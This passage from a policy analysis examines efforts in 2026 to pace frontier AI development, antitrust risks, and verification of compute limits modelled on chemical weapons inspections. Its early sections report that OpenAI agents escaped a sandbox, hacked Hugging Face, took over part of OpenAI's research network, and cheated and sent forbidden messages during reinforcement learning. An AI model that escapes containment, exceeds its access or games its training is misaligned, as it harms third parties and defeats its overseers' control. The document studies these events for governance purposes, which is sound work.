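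The delay would have mattered for an incident channel too. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, calling it "different from anything we had handled before" (quoted in Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). It knew that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose system it was. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own model until 20 July. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing until nine days after it began.

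Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI locked away the internal model behind most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI found that cheating and forbidden messages had become more common during one such training run, which had helped produce the internal model. The company also moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although some other research was slowly resuming.

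No rival had offered to pause in return, so OpenAI seems to have slowed down while others raced, which a developer should not do according to the worked example. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, because the agents had also taken over part of its research network and it needed to repair its defences. The pause was also temporary. In November, ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, verified a record score by GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the Astra models that OpenAI had been preparing in August.

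### The staff statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the text quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

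Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the software developer akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's staff were heavily over-represented, but more than half the signers worked for other companies. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

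The signers worried mainly that AI had begun to speed up AI research, so progress might outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They argued that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. The statement had more than a thousand names on the day it was published, so the organisers had probably begun collecting them earlier, perhaps before the public knew of OpenAI's role. The break-in may therefore have done more to help the statement than to prompt it.

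The day after the statement appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports this and argues that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. But if the companies had come to see the shared danger as large, their situation was closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because each would want to slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. The tools the signers wanted would help build that trust.

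On 4 September, the politicians who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to work together on coordinated pacing. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that it was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in. He accepted that it had done little damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in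 damage, a forecast that was not among the investigators' findings.

Amodei also tried to answer an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He agreed that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed that even one or two extra years of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

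He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety promises and who report incidents. Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

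The evaluators come first because they make it possible to check the other promises. Only the second step would slow companies down. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, describes how it might work. Companies could agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. They could also restrict the computing power used in training, how they organise training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

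### The replies and the private talks

The heads of three rival developers answered the same day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path, though details remained to be settled. He linked it to his company's call for an industry standards body. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote only "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

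None of the three accepted a specific limit. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's suggestion is much weaker than Amodei's and would not have prevented the break-in, because the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

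The companies had also been talking in private. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so the talks had probably begun before Amodei's essay. The three companies have not published any agreement from the talks.

### The antitrust lawsuit

Three days after Lehane's remark, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States and seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

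Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

Their case rests on the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds of agreement as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", including bare agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks the choice between these approaches would decide the outcome for a pacing agreement. If a court saw it as a bare limit on output, safety arguments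 would probably not save it. A court would see a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own development schedule, very differently.

Even the rule of reason might not help much. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that judges should weigh an agreement's effect on competition, not decide whether competition is good for the public. Amodei's argument for pacing resembles the engineers', since he says commercial competition makes AI more dangerous.

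The companies could argue that they never made an agreement. Three executives praised an essay, but their public statements didn't set a speed or a date. The private talks may be more dangerous for the companies, because a court could order them to disclose what they discussed.

Amodei had already written in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs use both remarks to argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

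A waiver would let competitors discuss specified safety measures without breaking antitrust law. If the Justice Department only promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue, so full protection would probably require an act of Congress. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research by competitors, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial. The companies would be safest if the government set the limits, because they would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

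The court does not appear to have ruled on the plaintiffs' claims as of 5 December 2026. The suit may already discourage the openness that cooperation needs. If a developer publicly promises to slow down if its rivals do, they have a reason to trust it, but plaintiffs can cite the promise as evidence of an agreement.

### Trump's accord and the objection from China

President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's essay. He said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

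On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a safety accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of control:

- They will monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
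- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the results and make sure that someone fixes any problems.

The promise about hacking suggests that the break-in influenced the accord. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signers did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. They made each company responsible for its own technology and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves. At the signing, Trump said that there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

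Separate duties of this kind are also easier to defend under antitrust law than a shared limit on how fast companies develop AI, because a company can hire an auditor without asking what its competitors plan to do.

The state-run Chinese newspaper *Global Times* also attacked Amodei's essay. Alberto quotes it as calling the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Chinese readers had some grounds for suspicion, because the pause Amodei proposed was in effect designed to keep China behind. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time without sacrificing the American lead, and he wants to keep the export controls on advanced chips.

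### A speed limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more specific way to slow down. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. Before passing a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

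Pachocki suggested defining a limit by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. If the N words that actually followed had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the model's perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). Suppose three successive words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

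An agreed limit would therefore be a perplexity that no company's model could go below without proof of adequate safeguards. This would let rivals compare very different models with one number, provided they used the same text and made sure no model had seen it in training. The limit would also cover improvements that a limit on computing power would miss.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of his figures support the case against relying on computing power alone. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were more capable than any earlier model, needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a cap at that level would not have restricted them.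 Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is probably the most serious. Companies first train a model to predict text, which lowers its perplexity, and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more useful, or more dangerous, without improving its predictions. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused after the break-in.

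Kaplan did not reject the idea of a common measure. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. The figures gave competitors some information about Anthropic's models before they had promised anything in return. Companies could use several measures together, such as perplexity and tests of hacking ability, though each extra measure would give them more to argue about. An agreed limit would raise the same antitrust problem as any other joint slowdown unless the government imposed the limit.

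On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

### What the companies have done so far

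| Status on 5 December 2026 | Step | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Done by one company | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Yes, for a time |
| Done by one company at a time | Anthropic, then OpenAI, arranged for embedded evaluators | Not by itself |
| Agreed by six companies | White House accord on controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| Discussed in private | Weeks of talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | No published result |
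| Proposed | Common limits on the speed of progress (Amodei, September) | It would |
| Proposed | Capability limits measured by perplexity (OpenAI, November) | It would, if the measure worked |
| Proposed | A law on frontier AI (Amodei, November) | It would |

OpenAI's pause is the only step in the table that is known to have slowed anyone down, and OpenAI took it alone.

### Evidence or commercial interest?

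Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Karpf says it was also telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader may gain from a slower race because its rivals have less chance to catch up. Warning that a product is dangerous can also advertise its power.

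The companies' earlier positions support this suspicion. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) shows that in late July each company's position closely matched its business. Nvidia, which sells chips to many developers, campaigned for open models that anyone can download. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented wide access to AI as a safeguard in itself. Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

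Commercial interest explains OpenAI's behaviour less well. OpenAI delayed its own research before any rival had promised to do the same, and its published account of the break-in included the warnings it had missed. It had to say something because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but it also chose to let outside investigators read the transcripts. The wish to protect a lead also doesn't explain why Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei, although they gave up little by doing so.

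Anthropic's planned share sale is weaker evidence of Amodei's motives than it looks. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes a tension between the company's warnings and its plans to raise money. A company that wants a high price for its shares usually promises fast growth, which a slowdown would make harder to deliver. Amodei may have calculated that investors would reward caution, or he may have thought the danger was serious enough to risk a lower share price.

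DuPont's managers had similarly mixed motives over CFCs. New evidence determined when they acted, and their commercial position shaped the rules they wanted. Here, the break-in and the growing automation of AI research probably explain why so many executives began to talk about slowing down in the same summer. Their interests probably help to explain why Amodei wanted a pause that preserved the American lead and why Musk preferred to leave research alone.

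Karpf's main objection is that the industry should not be left to regulate itself, even if Amodei is sincere. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the subscribers, likewise attacks "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. A law that set the limits would answer both objections and remove most of the antitrust risk. Amodei now supports such a law, but Trump, who would normally have to sign it, still describes AI as a race that only one side can win.

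## Checking that others comply: chemical inspections and what AI inspectors could check

Rivals can rely on a limit on AI only if each can check that the others are complying. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed by governments in January 1993, under which international inspectors visit private factories. Chemical companies backed the treaty even though inspections could expose their trade secrets. AI inspectors would have a harder job because the same chips and much of the same code can train both permitted and forbidden models.

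### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas in the First World War, and it later lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. By 1978 the industry's main trade association supported a global ban on the weapons themselves. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, the change began during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could ruin their reputations. They had also stopped making chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales. And they wanted to help write the treaty instead of having one forced on them.

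Governments became more eager too after Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, diplomats met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry group then met the negotiators regularly in Geneva and helped shape the rules for inspecting factories.

In June 1991 the chemical industry asked for inspections to cover more plants. The draft treaty focused on plants making certain chemicals with both civilian and military uses, most of which were in Western countries. The companies wanted random visits to any plant capable of making weapons, which would spread the burden more fairly. The US government liked the idea at first, then worked to narrow it to keep inspectors out of sensitive military sites. The Office of Technology Assessment says that military secrets caused much more trouble in the negotiations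 than trade secrets did. Negotiators on AI may likewise find companies easier to satisfy than armies and intelligence agencies.

Governments tested the inspections in real plants before they signed. Records of the Conference on Disarmament, where the talks took place, list an Australian report on one such visit in February 1992. American companies also tested the reporting and inspection rules, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a document from the ratification campaign. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a well-prepared company could protect its secrets, for example by covering sensitive equipment. It thought inspections might add only slightly to the risk of industrial espionage, since spies had many other methods.

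The treaty also gave countries a commercial reason to join. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading an important group of chemicals with non-members. ICCA, an international body of chemical industry associations, mentions this ban in a paper on what companies must do to comply with the treaty. American companies had a lot of trade to protect. *Business backs the CWC* quotes a plea for a quick Senate vote that mentions $60 billion in chemical exports.

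Some Americans remained opposed. At a 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, they called the inspections unconstitutional and warned that foreign competitors would use them to spy. The Senate approved the treaty that April, days before it took effect.

### Declarations, visits and managed access

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be made into mustard agent in one step. The treaty therefore lets companies make such chemicals but requires them to report the quantities. The reporting threshold is 100 grams a year for the most dangerous agents, 30 tonnes for old agents and ingredients that industry uses in bulk, and up to 200 tonnes for other organic chemicals.

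Each company sends its declaration to its own government, which passes the data to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors then make routine visits to check that activities at the plants match the declarations. Most plants get two to five days' notice and at most two visits a year.

A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in the other country, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, but it can use managed access, showing inspectors enough to check compliance while hiding the rest. It may cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If it hides something, it has to try to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

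Managed access suits chemistry because inspectors have a narrow question to answer. A test can show whether a sample contains a banned agent without revealing anything else about the factory's products. For managed access to suit an AI agreement, inspectors would need a similarly narrow question.

### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden ones

By July 2023, the inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes in members' declared stockpiles (OPCW, 2023). The treaty had 193 members, and only four countries remained outside it.

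The inspectors have been much less successful with weapons that governments hide. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed at least 1,144 people, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed. But the inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, and President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. Investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force unit had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, according to FDD (2025), an American research organisation.

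The OPCW learned far more about Syria's chemical weapons after Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that over 100 sites may have been involved in the weapons programme, and that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declaration remained unresolved. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared weapons, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The new government corrected the declaration in June and regained Syria's rights in the organisation on 9 July, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. As with the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, outsiders got the evidence they needed only after the government changed.

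By July 2025, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, which is meant to expose hidden weapons, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have preferred improvised missions, such as those to Syria. At that time, 51 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter their countries. The inspectors also generally cannot start an investigation themselves. The director-general told members in March 2026 that his staff had no authority to look into alleged chemical attacks in Sudan unless a government made a well-supported request. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would depend on governments being willing to accuse each other.

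### What would AI inspectors look for?

Computing power is the nearest AI equivalent of a controlled chemical. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count them without reading any code. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four of the eight specify a limit on how many operations a developer may use to train a model.

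Inspectors would have three tasks: supervising the chips that countries declare, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared chips. The OPCW's experience suggests that the last would be hardest, and Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion for technical reasons.

**Chip registers.** Seven of the eight proposals include a register of where chips are. New chips are fairly easy to record because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Older chips are harder to record, though the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but might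 leave about a million unaccounted for.

A register is no use if the chips have moved, so someone has to check where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates in-person inspections as established but invasive. Video inspections are less established and intrude mainly during setup. A newer idea is to ask owners at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. An owner who had smuggled those chips abroad could not return them. A register would reveal how much computing power each company has, which its competitors would like to know, but not what the chips are doing.

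**Satellites and power meters.** A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One analysis of satellite images identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 such chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

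Governments can already monitor data centres by satellite without anyone's permission and without exposing many secrets, much as foreign laboratories once measured fallout. But satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing, and a government might succeed in hiding one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Electricity records could help inspectors find such sites, since data centres use power steadily day and night. However, aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and inspectors would need the local power company's help to get the records.

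Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence, or that limit how fast they exchange data with other chips. Devices outside the chip would measure a server's power use and network traffic, which could show when a large training run was under way. Older chips have no such controls built in, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody yet knows whether external devices can cover every case.

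The devices would expose the timing and size of a company's projects. A rival might also fear that they could secretly spy on the chips or disable them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes ordinary site inspections as possible today, though they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. It cites earlier research that found that the strictest audits, which add hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Until such monitoring works, inspectors could insist that a company switch off any chips whose use it cannot explain, because they can easily verify that a chip is off.

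**Records of training runs.** Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could start from one copy, repeat the training that followed and check whether the result matches the next copy. This would catch a false account of a declared run, but it would miss a run that the developer left out of its records. Inspectors would also need the developer's data, methods and model, which are its most valuable secrets.

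*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to detect computing work that a company has not declared. Inspectors would record a timestamped hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The company would later have to show that its declared work accounted for all of this traffic. The method is still at the research stage, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody carried a model out on a disk.

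**Interviews and whistleblowers.** People can reveal things that instruments cannot, including hidden sites and a project's purpose. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the Assad era told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Safety concerns delayed the visit until January 2026, by which time the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been taken to a scrapyard in December and reportedly destroyed. In an AI inspection, digital evidence could disappear much faster.

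Governments could start interviewing AI staff and protecting whistleblowers now, without new technology. But a small secret project needs few people, and an authoritarian government can frighten them into silence. Employees also know trade secrets unrelated to compliance, so companies would want limits on what inspectors could ask.

### How much could a company divert?

An invented example shows how much the checks differ. A company declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together, the chips perform about 10²⁶ operations in a 30-day month. An agreement lets the company use them to serve customers but not to train a new model, and the company secretly diverts some to training.

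| Check | Share of a month's computing the company could divert |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count the chips | All of it, since no chips are missing |
| A power meter accurate to 5%, if the company says the diverted chips are serving customers | Possibly all of it, since the chips are expected to be busy |
| The same meter, if the company says the diverted chips are switched off | About 5% |
| Inspectors repeat 100 randomly chosen jobs | About 3%, with a 95% chance of getting caught |

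The last row assumes that all jobs are the same size and that repeating a job always exposes a false record. If 3% of the records are false, the chance that all 100 chosen jobs are genuine is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company would gain little by diverting more slowly. If it diverted 0.25% a month for a year, inspectors would repeat 1,200 jobs, and its chance of escaping detection would again be about 5%.

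Diverting 3% would give the company about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten examine bans training runs above 10²⁴, so the company would have enough for a run three times that size. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, over 300 times what the company would divert. A company unwilling to accept even a 10% chance of getting caught could divert only about 0.1%, too little to break any of these limits. Imperfect checks may therefore be enough if the penalty is severe and the limit is not too low.

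### Why China might refuse

The example assumes that inspectors are allowed in. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept outsiders examining its confidential models. China has also been suspicious of devices inside chips. In July 2025, after American politicians proposed that exported chips report their location, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

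China's weaker position gives it another reason to refuse inspections. Scharre and Lamberth point out that openness about weapons can reassure a rival but also show it where to attack. Inspectors in Chinese data centres would learn how many advanced chips the country has and how well it uses them, which would help American officials tighten export controls. The United States might be just as unwilling to admit Chinese inspectors. It rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001 partly to protect its companies' secrets.

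*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing these methods on export controls first, then using them for broader agreements. That makes technical sense, but it may be a poor way to win China's trust, because Chinese officials would first encounter the methods as part of a policy they see as an attempt to hold their country back.

China and the United States might do better to start by developing verification methods together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, find that verification research is one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation. They warn that joint projects can leak secrets or let one side plant a back door in shared equipment. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other, addressed a similar fear by allowing the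 observed country to inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. The two countries could likewise each take apart samples of a monitoring device before allowing it into their data centres, as long as inspectors could check that the installed devices were identical to the samples.

### Efficient algorithms make the limits leak

Limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve. If developers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the operations, the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the company diverted in the example would be enough to train a model that now takes 3 × 10²⁵. Kaplan's figures from Anthropic suggest that this is already a serious problem.

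Governments could lower the limit to compensate, but they would then have to find smaller sites. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 chips, but one with 1,000 can look like a supermarket. One of the eight proposals already calls for monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. New methods that let distant data centres train a model together would make hidden computing even harder to find.

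Koopmanschap and Barten expect the other two tasks to remain more feasible. Inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory and monitor each declared one however low the limit is, though at greater cost. This is a reason to start registering chips early, because inspectors won't have to search later for chips that are already registered. A limit based on perplexity would account for better algorithms, but inspectors would need access to the model, which is the access China is least likely to allow.

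### When should a limit end?

Governments may also refuse to sign an agreement if they cannot see how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training computation agreed by China and the members of NATO. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only include a procedure for a dissatisfied country to leave.

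Finke proposes that the cap last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. This combines two options. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the wait stockpiling chips. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent giving the council control.

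A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the members would have time to respond before it was ready. The notice would also give the other members time to resume their own projects, so a single withdrawal could restart the race.

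Finke focuses mainly on how to relax a cap, but better algorithms could require tightening it. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its caps by vote, without a new treaty. An AI agreement would probably need a similar power, and more frequent reviews than the protocol's.

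## Which evidence moved whom: the cases compared

Inspections are useful only once governments or companies have agreed on something to inspect. The table below compares the evidence that came before the main decisions described in earlier sections. Each delay is the time between the evidence and the agreement or promise that followed.

| Evidence | Who produced it | Who changed position | Delay | Result | Did it hold? |
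|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout measurements, from 1954 | Laboratories in many countries | The US, Soviet and British governments | 9 years | Ban on open-air nuclear tests | Mostly |
| Seismic detection of hidden tests, from 1958 | Seismologists from both blocs and neutral countries | The US government | 38 years | Ban on all nuclear tests | Not in force, but mostly observed |
| Theory that gene splicing might spread disease, 1971 | Biologists in the field | Biologists worldwide | 3 years | Temporary pause, then safety rules | Yes |
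| Argument that biological weapons were of little military use, 1969 | A biologist and US government advisers | The US government | 3 years | Ban on biological weapons | The Soviet Union cheated for two decades |
| Theory that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems, 2024 | Biologists, some of whom had wanted to build them | Researchers, funders and the US government | 19 months | US funding ban, but no treaty | Too early to say |
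| Theory that CFCs destroy ozone, 1974, and the ozone hole, 1985 | University and British scientists | Governments | 13 years from the theory, 2 from the hole | Montreal Protocol | Yes, and members tightened it |
| Ozone losses over the United States and Europe, 1988 | Over 100 scientists, one of them from DuPont | DuPont | Under 2 weeks | Promise to stop making CFCs | Slowly |
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | A presidential commission | US reactor operators | 9 months | Inspections of each other's plants | Yes, with lapses |
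| Chernobyl accident, 1986 | Swedish monitors, then Soviet officials | Governments, including the Soviet one | 5 months | Treaties on warnings and emergency help | Still in force |
| Fukushima accident, 2011 | Japanese authorities | Japan and Germany, at home | No treaty | Non-binding action plan | Nothing binding to break |
| Iraqi gas attacks in the 1980s, then trial inspections | Governments and chemical companies | Governments | About 10 years | Ban on chemical weapons, with inspectors | Mostly, but Syria cheated |
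| International AI Safety Reports, 2025 and 2026 | About 100 experts | No government, as far as the public record shows | None yet | No limits on AI | The United States withdrew its backing |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, with some support from British testers | The Trump administration | 5 months | Dialogue and incident channel with China | Too early to say |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Both companies and outside investigators | Heads of AI companies | Under 3 months | Voluntary outside checks, but no shared speed limit | Too early to say |

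The delay between evidence and response is only a rough guide to how persuasive the evidence was. DuPont responded to the 1988 findings within two weeks, but it had been arguing about CFCs for 14 years by then. The fastest agreements between governments, which followed Chernobyl and Mythos, also required very little of them.

### What each kind of evidence did

Theoretical arguments persuaded biologists who could check every step themselves. They gave up some gene-splicing experiments, and later mirror bacteria, before any harm had occurred. Theory had less effect on companies with a product to sell. After scientists proposed in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, the United States banned most CFC sprays, but DuPont kept making CFCs for other uses.

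Measurements were more persuasive when sceptics could repeat them or had helped to make them. Who made a measurement seems to have mattered about as much as how good it was. Laboratories in several countries measured fallout for themselves. A DuPont scientist sat on the Ozone Trends Panel. The dispute over the size of Soviet tests eased after each superpower had measured one of the other's explosions at close range. In 1959, by contrast, Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider American data from Nevada.

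Expert consensus had more effect where governments already had decisions to make, as they did under the treaty that the ozone panels informed. There was no such treaty for the AI Safety Reports.

Mythos is the only capability demonstration in the table, so it supports only tentative conclusions. It alarmed American officials who had shown little interest in talks with China. They were probably alarmed because they already understood hacking. Accidents also brought quick responses, but mainly to the failure people had just seen. After Chernobyl, governments promised to warn each other, and after the Hugging Face attack, AI companies promised outside checks. No accident in the table led rivals to limit a technology together.

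Evidence that compliance could be checked affected how much the parties could ban, but it did not make anyone want an agreement. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance and left out the rest. Thirty years later, trial inspections at chemical plants helped negotiators to include private factories in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

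### Companies and governments

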